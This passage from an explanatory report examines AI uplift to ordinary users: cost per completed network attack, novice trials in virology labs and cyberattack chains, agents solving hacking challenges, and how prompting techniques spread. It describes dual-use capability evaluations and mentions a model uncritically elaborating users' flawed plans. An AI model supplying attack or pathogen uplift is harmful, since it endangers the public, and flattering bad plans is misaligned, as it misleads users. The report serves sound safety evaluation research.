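AISI compared the cost of open-weight models with that of older, larger closed models on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times as much as DeepSeek V4 Pro at $0.28. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. AISI based these figures on the developers' advertised prices but ran the open-weight models through other providers, so actual costs may differ. DeepSeek V4 Pro looks extremely cheap compared with a large closed model, but only about average compared with a small one. Semafor's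 columnist writes that Kimi K3 looks efficient on paper but uses far more tokens than its American rivals.

These comparisons also leave out the cost of failed attempts, which matters most for tasks at the limit of a model's ability. If attempts are independent, the expected cost of one success is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. A full run on AISI's 32-step network cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Kimi K3 completed one run in ten, and the strongest closed model completed six or seven in ten. If each run cost $46 with Kimi K3 and $85 with the closed model, the expected cost of one complete attack would be about $460 with Kimi K3 and about $130 with the closed model.

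## What ordinary users get from a model that experts have tested

Once a capable model is free or cheap, what the public can do with it depends on the user gap, the difference between what experts and ordinary users can get from it. Researchers have run several trials with ordinary users since mid-2025, mostly in biology, medicine and computer security. Users gained a great deal in some trials and almost nothing in others.

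### One set of tasks, four groups

A full trial sets the same tasks for four groups and records how often each succeeds.

| Symbol | Who does the tasks |
|---|---|
| M | The model alone |
| U₁ | Ordinary users with the model |
| U₀ | Ordinary users without it, usually with internet search |
| E₁ | Experts with the model |

In these symbols, uplift and the user gap are:

uplift = U₁ − U₀

user gap = E₁ − U₁

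Neither formula includes M, the model's score on its own. Evaluators usually have M first, because running a model costs much less than recruiting people, and many readers treat it as a forecast of U₁. The error in that forecast is the shortfall, M − U₁, which is positive when users with the model score lower than the model does alone and negative when they score higher. If nobody has tested experts with the model, evaluators also have to use M in place of E₁, which is reasonable only if experts add little to what the model does alone.

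The model-alone score reflects some expert help. Somebody who knew the subject wrote the test question, chose the relevant facts and used the right terms, which an ordinary user has to do alone. The format of a test can also lower a model's score. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) compared two ways of asking how urgently a patient needs care. In one, the model had to pick one of four letters, even if it would normally have asked a question first. Five models averaged 63.6% in that format and 70.1% when the request was worded more naturally.

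Uplift figures also need a unit. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term, partly because the word doesn't specify what quantity a study estimates. For example, a rise from 1% to 4% is a fourfold improvement but only 3 percentage points, while a rise from 40% to 70% is 30 points but less than a doubling.

### Biology questions at a computer

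*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) came close to the full design. The researchers, mainly from the AI data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Some worked with several leading models of mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, while others had only the internet. The eight sets of tasks ranged from multiple-choice questions to programming jobs, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest.

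Accuracy was about 5% among the novices without models and just over 17% among those with them, or about three and a half times as high. The reported "4.16× more accurate" (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio, which compares successes per failure in the two groups. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats 4.16 as if it were a ratio of accuracies. The uplift is large by either measure, but the novices with models still got most of the questions wrong.

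On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, novices scored 10.4% with the internet alone and 41.3% with models, while experts without models scored 31.0%. Novices with models outscored experts without them on three of the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. The comparison may favor the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Nobody tested experts with the models, so the gap between expert and novice users is unknown.

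The study does allow a comparison with the models alone.

| Test | Novices with models | Models alone | Shortfall (M − U₁) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% | 24 points |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% | 18 points |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% (average model) | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model) | −7 points |

On the first test in the table, the novices would have roughly doubled their score if they had copied a good model's answers. Many of them tried to check the models' work, but Zhang and colleagues found that those who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Deferring makes sense for a person who can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, if the model is right more often than they are.

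Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, was the exception. Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with the models helped more on its open-ended questions. However, a few participants had found questions from this test online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on it early. Part of the novices' advantage may therefore not be real.

On one of the eight sets, a long virology task, novices with models did no better than those without (53.4% against 58.2%). The researchers had given everyone the published paper the task was based on. If models help novices mainly by finding the right source, giving everyone that source would remove most of the benefit. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so this result is weaker evidence than the rest.

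Only ten of the study's participants, none with a science background, did the written and multiple-choice tests, so a few unusually good or bad users could have noticeably changed those scores. The other 47, who could program, did the coding tasks. Some participants also had experience testing language models, so they were beginners at biology but not at using AI.

Users working with a model sometimes do clearly better than the model alone. In *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (2026), people answered questions using an assistant that looks up passages in documents before it replies, and they outperformed the assistant alone with every model tested. They could ask again when an answer looked wrong and read the source document themselves. A novice asking about virology usually has no such way to notice an error.

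### Novices in a laboratory

The largest trial of hands-on work used models of the same generation and found far less uplift. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to have access to both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters. Everyone first took a four-hour course on using language models.

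Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work on five tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, worked without human help and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from. The main outcome, fixed in advance, was completion of a core sequence of three tasks.

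Four of the 77 people with models completed it (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so access to models may have cut the completion rate to about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half. With two more successes, the model group would have had the higher rate.

Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish. Outside forecasters also greatly overestimated how many would finish. At the actual completion rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

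Even a small number of completions helps to estimate the completion rate. If 4 people in 77 succeed, the true rate for people like them is very probably below 13%. The trial therefore rules out both the 40% rate that the researchers had planned for and the possibility that these models let most novices finish the sequence in eight weeks. It can't rule out a rise from 6% to 12%. Such a rise might disappoint a university teaching students, but for a government worried about the rare person who succeeds, it would mean twice as many such people.

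Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches the one for the core sequence by coincidence.) The estimated probability of any benefit was 85.5%. They decided on this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less trust than the main result. It makes a very large average effect unlikely but is consistent with anything from mild harm to a substantial benefit.

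The people with models did get further before they failed, which a count of completed sequences would not show. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. On the cell-culture task, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they finished about six days earlier. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance by the usual standard, but it was significant among participants who attended nearly all sessions.

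The participants' records also suggest what went wrong. The models were good at step-by-step instructions but often made errors on the task that required precise analysis of genetic sequences, and novices were poorly equipped to notice them. Forty per cent of the model group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph is an obvious way to ask whether something looks right. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model. Over the weeks, participants with models came to find them less helpful, while the other group became more convinced that models would have helped.

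Participants used anywhere from almost no tokens to 1.4 million, but neither heavier use nor the number of uploaded images predicted who would succeed at cell culture. This is evidence against the idea that novices failed simply because they asked too little. They may have asked the wrong questions, or they may have struggled with the manual work.

AISI has reported stronger results for novices. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, AISI found that non-experts with a model are almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for a comparable project as those with only the internet. That fits the computer-based results, since a plan is a written product. AISI also found that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have a model. That finding doesn't show how much the model helped, because novices can sometimes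 succeed without one. In Hong and colleagues' trial, more than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, which experts had expected to be hard for beginners.

### Patients describing their symptoms

A patient who asks a model a medical question has information that the model lacks and may not know which parts of it matter.

*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Bean and colleagues (2025) in which models identified the condition in about 95% of cases when given written case descriptions, but in about 35% when laypeople had to supply the details in conversation. Breda and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to users giving incomplete or misrepresented information. If that is right, a model with more medical knowledge would have helped little, because users still would not have given it the facts it needed.

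Breda and colleagues at Google tested a remedy with 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app. They randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions of a symptom-checking assistant. One was a plain model that let the user lead the conversation, as most chat services do. The other four asked questions before settling on a diagnosis. Two of these followed the standard questions that doctors learn in training, and two let the model decide what to ask.

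The versions that asked questions were on average 27.6% more accurate than the plain one. An answer counted as accurate if the correct condition was among the five the assistant listed. Accuracy was 77.5% with the standard questions and 72.1% with the model's own, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Users needed no training, because the assistant asked for information they would otherwise have left out.

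The assistant's lists were also more accurate than those of doctors who read the same conversations, and most of the advantage was in cases where the doctors felt unsure. But these doctors couldn't ask their own questions, so the result doesn't show how the assistant compares with a visit to a doctor.

Only 1,228 of the participants reported a diagnosis from a health professional that the researchers could use as a criterion. The study scored the assistant's list, but a patient still has to read that list, judge it and decide what to do, and might act on the first answer when the third is right. The trial supports the claim that a model can draw out missing information, but it doesn't measure whether the model improves patients' own conclusions.

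### Simulated users

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so developers often use a second language model to simulate the user. They give it a description of the user's problem and have it talk to the model under test. If simulated users behaved like real ones, evaluators could estimate U₁ on the day a model came out.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models playing the customer in the 165 tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles customer-service requests. The simulated customers were too cooperative, wrote in much the same way as one another, and showed little of the vagueness and frustration of real customers. Agents succeeded more often with them than with people, and the simulated customers also rated the service more favourably.

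An overly helpful simulated user doesn't reproduce the behaviour that makes real users get worse results than the model does on its own. If patients leave out a symptom because they don't know that it matters, a simulated patient that recites its whole description will make the conversation look much easier than it is.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran τ-bench's retail tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Tests with simulated users overestimated the agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks but underestimated it on hard ones. The simulated users were least accurate as substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. An evaluator therefore can't correct a simulated result by subtracting a fixed number of points, because the correction depends on the task and the users, and finding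 it requires a trial with people.

### Hacking with a chatbot and with an agent

In computer security, the model can in principle do nearly all of the work itself, but the trials with chatbots found little uplift. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants included novices and people with technical training. Half could use AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Each of the three challenges was a complete attack made up of several steps.

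Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chains, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants, but most estimates were too uncertain to rule out the possibility that AI had no effect. Novices gained most on the first questions of a chain. Aguirre and colleagues think that AI gave them some basic skills and the motivation to continue, without making them much better at every later step.

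A smaller study, *Script Kiddie Uplift*, reports a similar result. In 101 attempts at eight tasks, 38 novices got nearly one step further on average when they had code written by a model. As in the biology laboratory, partial progress was easier to detect than complete success.

Refusals accounted for some of the difficulty. Half of the participants with AI in the RAND trial had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. Evaluators often test a version of the model without safeguards, so part of the gap between their results and the public's may come from the product's restrictions rather than users' lack of skill. That part disappears if someone removes the restrictions, as anyone can with an open-weight model. But in Zhang and colleagues' biology study, about 90% of the participants with models gave no sign of having trouble with restrictions.

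RAND then gave the same hacking challenges to Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6. The agent solved each one in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The human participants had been allowed eight hours. The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person had to step in only when a process got stuck.

This is a striking change in a few months, but RAND again measured M, not U₁. The people running the agent were researchers who knew that the challenges could be solved and could tell when the agent had finished. RAND's conclusion that novices could now do the same is probably right for challenges of this kind, where the agent needs almost nothing from its user, but no novices took part in the second test. The models had also improved between the two tests, so the result doesn't separate the benefit of a better model from that of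 an agent that acts by itself.

Results from a hacking competition give some reason to doubt that beginners gain as much from AI agents as experts do. Hack The Box, which runs hacking contests and training, compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that didn't, over three days and 36 challenges. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (IT Brief New Zealand, 2026) reports that agents made experienced teams considerably more productive, while less skilled teams had weaker results. The teams chose whether to use agents, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, if agents made skill irrelevant, beginners should have gained the most.

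### Will the user gap close?

One interpretation of these trials is that the gap between what models do alone and what people do with them will last, because users leave things out, fail to notice errors and follow up on the wrong answer, and a more knowledgeable model doesn't change that. If so, model-alone scores will keep overstating what ordinary people can do, perhaps by more each year as models improve.

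Or the gap may be a passing feature of chatbots. A chatbot waits for the right question and leaves its user to carry out the advice. An agent can ask for the missing facts, run the commands, check the outcome and try again. On this view, novices will soon get nearly everything that the model can do alone. (Practice and better product design would help them too.)

The two views lead to different predictions for the next generation of models. In 2025, novices scored about half as much as the models did on the molecular biology test. If that proportion holds and a new model scores 80% alone, novices would score 41%.

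| Trial | If the gap lasts | If the gap is temporary |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with a model that scores 80% alone on the molecular biology test | About 41% | Close to 80% |
| RAND's human trial, repeated with agents | Novices still fail the harder attack chains | Most novices complete them |
| Novices and experts given the same agent | Experts remain far ahead | Both groups do about equally well |
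| Hong and colleagues' trial, repeated with current models | Few people complete the core sequence | Completions rise clearly |

None of these studies made exactly those comparisons, but several results are relevant. The Fitbit study is the best evidence that a model can make up for what users fail to say, because participants were randomly assigned to versions. RAND's second test makes it plausible that novices with agents would now complete the harder chains. The Hack The Box results are weaker evidence against this, because the teams weren't randomly assigned.

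Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the safety report that accompanies a release) also compares biologists using the model with the model working alone. Biologists with PhDs had 16 hours to write a detailed laboratory plan, and graders counted the errors that would have made it fail. Twelve biologists who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 such errors, while the model working alone as an agent averaged 4.0 over five runs. Biologists who used the older Claude Opus 4.6 had averaged 6.6.

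The groups are too small for a difference of 0.3 errors to be meaningful. But on this task the average biologist added little or nothing to what the model did alone, as one would expect if the user's skill were ceasing to matter. A biologist did produce the best plan, which contained two serious errors, while every run by the model alone contained at least three. However, twelve people had more chances than five runs to produce an exceptional result. The trial also had no novices, so it can't show whether they would have done as well as the biologists.

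Other observations in the same document are evidence that the gap will last. In a separate exercise, graders noticed that the model sometimes elaborated a user's unworkable idea without questioning it, so a person who starts with a bad plan may end up with a more detailed plan that still doesn't work. Several specialists thought the model helped most in the areas they knew least about, but one of them pointed out that people are also least able to spot mistakes outside their own field. Users' impressions of how much a model helps are therefore a poor substitute for scoring their work.

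The evidence suggests that the gap will probably close first on computer tasks where the agent can do every step and check the result, such as the hacking challenges. When the model needs facts that only the user has, it can ask for them, and the Fitbit study suggests that this recovers a good part of what is lost. Physical work will likely take longest. An agent can ask for a photograph that the user would never have thought to send, but it can't steady the user's hands. As Anthropic says of its own trial, even a plan with no errors still has to be carried out.

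A more decisive trial would randomly assign novices to a chatbot or an agent built on the same model. It would also test the model alone, and experts using the agent, on the same tasks. In a review of the risk assessment for Claude Mythos 5.1, the outside group MCNAIR encouraged Anthropic to scale up its evaluations with human participants. Such trials also have to be quick. Active Site, the organisation behind the laboratory trial, describes its result as a snapshot of AI in mid-2025, but published it in February 2026. RAND published its trial with GPT-5 in late May 2026, nine months after the model came out. By then anyone could download DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI considers about as capable as GPT-5.

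## How techniques spread from experts to general users

Ordinary users can get results that once took an expert if someone else does the expert's work for them. Developers may train a technique into the model, a company may build it into a product, or a programmer may publish it as a tool. Otherwise, users have to learn the technique themselves.

| Route | Example | What the user no longer needs to know | What the user still needs |
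|---|---|---|---|
| Trained into the model | A model that reasons in steps before it answers | That the technique exists | Access to that model |
| Built into a product | A chat service that decides when to reason | Which model or setting suits the question | An account |
| Published as a tool | A scaffold or prompt that anyone can copy | How to build it | To have heard of it, and to know when to use it |
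| Learned by users | More exact descriptions for an image generator | How someone discovered the technique | The technique itself, and practice |

A technique built into a product update can reach hundreds of millions of people within days, but it spreads more slowly when each person has to learn it. A technique may also spread by several of these routes in turn. Step-by-step reasoning (chain of thought) spread by all four in about five years.

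### Step-by-step reasoning, 2020 to 2025

When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, some early users reached it through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game built on it. In *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly*, one of them describes getting the model to add up a list of numbers. The player asked for a two-step method, corrected the model's explanation of the first step, and then ran two copies of the model. One returned the first number on the list and the other kept the running total. Finding prompts that worked took so long that the player almost quit several times. A reader who pasted in the opening question got a muddled answer, and the player replied that the reader had probably given up too soon.

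According to *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret* (2026), anonymous posters on 4chan, an online forum, noticed in late 2020 that GPT-3 could solve maths problems it had just failed if they told it to show its work first.

Researchers then wrote the technique down. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) describes one forerunner, the "scratchpad", as a space for intermediate calculations used mainly with computer programs. Wei, Wang and colleagues published the best-known version in January 2022, in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They put a few solved problems into the prompt, each with its reasoning written out. With eight such examples, Google's PaLM reached the highest score at the time on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, beating a version of GPT-3 that developers had fine-tuned and combined with a second model to check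 its answers.

Users still had to write the examples or find someone else's. Soon they didn't need examples at all. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) notes that the instruction "Let's think step by step" was enough to start the reasoning. Anyone could copy that sentence, but they had to know that it helped.

*Large Language Models' Reasoning Stalls* (2025) compared GPT-4 with later models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, and found that the later ones often reasoned in steps without being told to. The study took this as clear evidence that companies had trained them to. But every model except GPT-4 reasoned best when told to work "bottom up", from the given facts towards the conclusion, so a user who knew this still had an advantage.

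OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. In *From Medprompt to o1*, Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024) compared it with Medprompt, an elaborate expert method that combines three techniques to help GPT-4 answer medical questions. Some of the same researchers had developed Medprompt the year before. On MedQA, a collection of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt scored 90.2%, while o1-preview scored 96.0% without any special prompting.

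o1-preview also outscored Medprompt, by 98.2% to 92.7%, on a Japanese licensing exam held after o1-preview's training data ended, so memorised questions can't easily explain its lead. It scored lower than Medprompt on one set of clinical questions, by 93.6% to 95.8%. Nori and colleagues also tried Medprompt's three techniques on o1-preview, and the results varied widely between them.

| Part of Medprompt | With GPT-4 | With o1-preview |
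|---|---|---|
| Asking for written reasoning | Helped | Unnecessary, and OpenAI advises against it |
| Adding solved examples similar to the question | Helped | Lowered accuracy on average |
| Running the question several times and taking a majority vote | Helped | Still helped on every benchmark, at extra cost |

An ordinary user of o1-preview could do better than an expert had done with GPT-4 Turbo less than a year earlier. An expert who paid for several runs could do better still. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from training the technique into the model, since o1-preview may also have been better in other ways.

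Until GPT-5 arrived on 7 August 2025, users had to switch manually between models for fast answers, reasoning and programming (9to5Mac, 2025). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes a single system, available to all users, that automatically determines when to reason for longer.

Three days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published figures (quoted in Willison, 2025) showing that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers, who pay $20 a month, from 7% to 24%. Outsiders can't check these company figures, which cover the first few days, when many people were probably trying out the new model. Even so, Plus subscribers had been able to use reasoning models for eleven months, and before the increase 93% of them didn't use one on a typical day. Some had no question that needed one, but the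 menu evidently put many others off.

### Programming scaffolds

The two copies of GPT-3 in the AI Dungeon experiment were in effect a scaffold that the player operated by hand. In 2023 hobbyists automated this work with programs such as AutoGPT, which ran GPT-4 in a loop and let it choose its next task. These programs often got stuck. By 2024 research teams had built scaffolds that almost doubled Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified, but users had to install research software and know how to run it.

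Companies then sold this scaffolding in ready-made products, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Users of these agents don't have to know how to give a model access to files, feed error messages back to it or keep a long job within its memory. By early 2026 the best models needed little scaffolding on SWE-bench Verified, but users still have to describe the job and judge whether the result is what they wanted.

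OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that by June 2026, Codex produced 64% of the tokens that OpenAI's business customers generated with Codex and ChatGPT combined. An agent like Codex can write thousands of lines during one job, so the share of those customers' employees using one may have been far lower than 64%.

### How much users learn for themselves

After a model is updated, users can get still more from it by changing how they use it. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) measured this effect for image generators in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*. In December 2023 they gave 1,893 people 25 minutes to reproduce a picture as closely as possible by writing prompts. They randomly assigned people to OpenAI's DALL-E 2 or its successor DALL-E 3, without telling them which, and scored every image by its similarity to the target.

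People with DALL-E 3 made better copies, and they wrote prompts that were 24% longer. To separate the two causes, Jahani and colleagues later ran the prompts written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3 as well. If Q(model, prompts) is the average similarity, then

total gain = [Q(new, old) − Q(old, old)] + [Q(new, new) − Q(new, old)].

The first bracket is the gain from the better model with unchanged prompts, and the second is the gain from better prompts on the new model. They were 0.0084 and 0.0079, out of a total gain of 0.0164 on the similarity scale, so about half of the improvement came from users changing their prompts. When the researchers ran the longer prompts on DALL-E 2, they found no clear benefit, because the old model couldn't use the extra detail. An evaluator who tests a new model with last year's prompts measures only the first gain, and may miss much of what users will get from the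 model once they are used to it.

The researchers gave a third group DALL-E 3 with its normal product setting, in which GPT-4 rewrote each prompt without telling the user. This was an attempt to automate the user's prompting, but it erased 58% of the gain from the better model. GPT-4 had added details that weren't in the target picture or slightly changed what people had asked for. Building a technique into a product can make results worse if the designers' purpose differs from the user's.

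Jahani and colleagues offer a simple theory of how better models affect the gap between skilled and unskilled users. If a user puts in as much effort as is worthwhile, the quality of the result is

Q = 1 − k / (θs),

where θ is the model's capacity, s is the user's skill and k is the cost of effort. Take k = 0.05 and two users with skills of 0.4 and 0.8. With a model of capacity 0.5, they reach 0.75 and 0.875. With a model of capacity 1, they reach 0.875 and about 0.94, so doubling the capacity halves the gap between them. The narrowing follows from the assumption that a better model can make up for a lack of skill. The experiment agreed with it, in that weaker participants gained more from the new model than stronger ones.

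These people learned within one session and without instruction, which suggests the user gap could close quickly. But they had unusually good conditions for learning, since the target picture was on the screen next to each attempt. A novice who asks a model about a failed cell culture can't see at a glance which answer is closer to the truth.

AI companies have data on millions of real conversations, but these are harder to interpret. Anthropic (2026) examined a week of Claude use in February 2026 and compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users. The experienced users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed. The difference was about 3 points when Anthropic compared the two groups on the same narrow kinds of task, and about 4 when it also accounted for the model, country and type of use. Claude judged which conversations had succeeded,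 so part of the difference could come from how experienced users write.

Anthropic mentions that early adopters may have been more skilled from the start and that people who got poor results may have left. Its statistical controls don't rule out either possibility, and the second alone can produce a difference of this size. In an invented example, 50 of 100 new users succeed in 80% of their conversations and the other 50 in 60%, for an average of 70%. If 25 of the less successful users give up within six months, the remaining 75 average 73.3%, even though nobody has learned anything.

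Anthropic's data are consistent with people learning to use Claude better, but the effect is probably smaller than 5 points and could be close to zero. Researchers could measure how much people learn by following the same users from the day they sign up, including those who leave. They could also give new and experienced users identical tasks, if they could measure what the experienced users knew when they started.

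OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) measures how unevenly people use the company's products by counting reasoning tokens, the tokens a model produces while working out an answer. A Plus user at the 95th percentile used seven times as many as the median user, and almost three times as many per message. The remaining difference, roughly a factor of two, would come from sending more messages. Among businesses' active ChatGPT users, 14% had never used reasoning and 19% had never used data analysis.

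These are also company data, from a document that promotes OpenAI's programmes for helping governments increase their use of AI. Reasoning tokens measure effort rather than success, so a physicist who asks hard questions will use more of them than someone who asks for recipes, even if both get everything they want. The 14% is easier to interpret, because those people or their employers were paying for a feature they had never tried.

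Firms' use of OpenAI's products has become more unequal. According to *Enterprise signals*, the top tenth of firms by use generated 2.6 times as much text per active user as typical firms in January 2026, and 8.3 times as much by the time of the report. Some of this growth is probably due to a few firms giving long jobs to agents. OpenAI reselects the top tenth by use each month, so the ratio is weak evidence about whether employees at these firms are more skilled. Still, use can remain very unequal, and even become more so, while every firm can buy the same product.

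The mix of ordinary users is changing too. OpenAI (2026) reports that ChatGPT use spread beyond early adopters in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic saw personal conversations rise from 35% to 42% of Claude use between November and February, partly because more casual users signed up. If newcomers are less skilled than existing users, average results can fall even while every individual improves.

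### Adoption curves

Marketing researchers have a standard formula for how new products spread. The American economist Frank Bass published it in 1969:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F).

F is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted the product, and dF/dt is the speed at which that share grows. The term 1 − F is the share who have yet to adopt. The coefficient p represents adoption that doesn't depend on other people, for instance because of advertising. The coefficient q represents imitation, and its effect grows with the number of people who already have the product. Starting from zero adopters, the solution is

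F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p) e^(−(p+q)t)).

Textbooks often use p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 a year, the averages that Sultan, Farley and Lehmann found in a 1990 review of earlier applications. With these values, adoption reaches 4% after one year, 15% after three, 33% after five and 81% after ten. It grows fastest at about six years, when there are many adopters to imitate and still many people left to persuade.

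The formula assumes that people decide individually. That is reasonable for a washing machine, and also for a programming scaffold that each user has to find and install. When a company changes a default setting, most users make no decision at all. On the textbook curve, it takes about 17 months to go from 1% to 7% and about 28 months to go from 7% to 24%. Daily use of reasoning models rose by those amounts among free and Plus users within about three days of GPT-5's release. (Daily use isn't quite the same thing as adoption, so the comparison is a rough one.)

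Use can also drop suddenly, which the Bass curve doesn't allow for. On 7 August, the component of ChatGPT that chose between fast answers and reasoning stopped working for part of the day. Altman said in a post reproduced by Willison that this had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". A company can also withdraw a feature or move it to a more expensive plan.

A forecaster who expects a technique to become a default needs to estimate how likely a company is to make the change by a given date, and how often the feature will then be used. A curve fitted to past users can't provide the first estimate. The second matters because a default may reach few people on any one day. ChatGPT's automatic model selection was meant for everyone, but on a given day only 7% of free users received an answer from a reasoning model.

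### Advanced users as a preview

In 1986 Eric von Hippel, who studies innovation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed looking to advanced users to anticipate later demand. He defined lead users as people who have a need months or years before most of the market does and expect to benefit a great deal from meeting it, so they often build something themselves. The AI Dungeon player fits this description well.

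Urban and von Hippel tested the idea in 1988 with software for designing circuit boards. They found lead users among the software's customers and developed a product concept with some of them. A wider sample of customers strongly preferred this concept to the alternatives. In 2002 Lilien and colleagues compared projects at 3M. Product ideas developed with lead users had average forecast sales of $146 million in their fifth year, more than eight times the forecast for ideas from ordinary projects.

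Both results support the idea, but the first study recorded stated preferences and the second used sales forecasts, so neither checked a prediction against what people later bought. They show that lead users can supply promising ideas, but not that most of what lead users do will spread. Step-by-step reasoning is a striking success in hindsight, but forums in 2020 were full of other tricks, and nobody seems to have counted how many reached the public. Without that count, we can't say how likely today's expert techniques are to reach general users.

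### Techniques that stop working

Experts and enthusiasts can also be wrong about which techniques help. Many people begin a prompt by telling the model it is an expert, such as a world-class physicist. In *Prompting Science Report 4*, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested this on difficult academic questions and found that it didn't reliably improve accuracy. An expert role in the wrong subject sometimes made the answers worse, and telling the model it was a young child often did.

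Lennart Meincke, one of the researchers, said in Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert* that people had expected expert roles to help when language models first came out, "but it matters less today". That may mean that the technique worked on older models but no longer does, or that it never did much. Only the first would show a forecaster that newer models have made an expert skill unnecessary.

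In an earlier report in the series, *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found other prompting advice unreliable. Being polite to a model and restricting the form of its answers each raised its performance on some questions and lowered it on others. They concluded that it is hard to know beforehand whether a given way of prompting will help with a particular question.

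Outdated techniques can hurt people who have learned them well. Someone who collected solved examples for GPT-4 in 2023 would have got worse answers from o1-preview by continuing to use them, while a beginner who just asked the question would have avoided the problem. The gap between experts and beginners can then shrink because the experts' methods no longer help, even if beginners have learned nothing. It may widen again when experts work out how to use the new model. Participants in Jahani and colleagues' study did this with DALL-E 3, though people at every skill level adapted.

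### Skill that text doesn't carry

All four routes work best for techniques that someone can put into words or code, and much laboratory skill can't be expressed that way. In the early 1970s the British sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories trying to build a new kind of gas laser, the TEA laser. He found that no laboratory succeeded from published descriptions alone. Those that built a working laser had been in personal contact with people who already had one, though such contact wasn't always enough. The scientists who wrote the descriptions often didn't know which details mattered, so they weren't necessarily hiding anything when they left some out. Collins and others use the term "tacit knowledge" for skill that a person has but can't fully state.

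Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons proliferation, made a similar argument about biological weapons in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). She examined past state programmes and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, and argued that materials and written instructions were not enough. Success depended heavily on experienced people working together for a long time, which secrecy and poor management often prevented.

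Language models learn mostly from what people have written, so they can't easily learn what nobody has written down. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial is consistent with this, since its participants rated YouTube, where they could watch someone's hands, above any single model. But models can now interpret photographs, and kits and automated instruments can do some of the work that used to require manual skill. Neither Collins nor Ouagrham-Gormley studied people with that kind of help, so their evidence is a better guide to what people can do with written instructions than to what a camera and a well-equipped laboratory might add.

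## Scoring forecasts of capability and diffusion

Predictions about later scores, availability lags and what ordinary users can do all come from some method, even if it is only extending a straight line on a chart. Forecasters can test the method on past data before they rely on it. After they publish a forecast, anyone can score it against what happened.

### Testing a method on the past

A backtest has four steps.

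1. Choose a cut-off date, such as 1 January 2024, and remove everything that nobody could have known by then.
2. Fit the method to the remaining data and forecast the results for a later date, say twelve months on.
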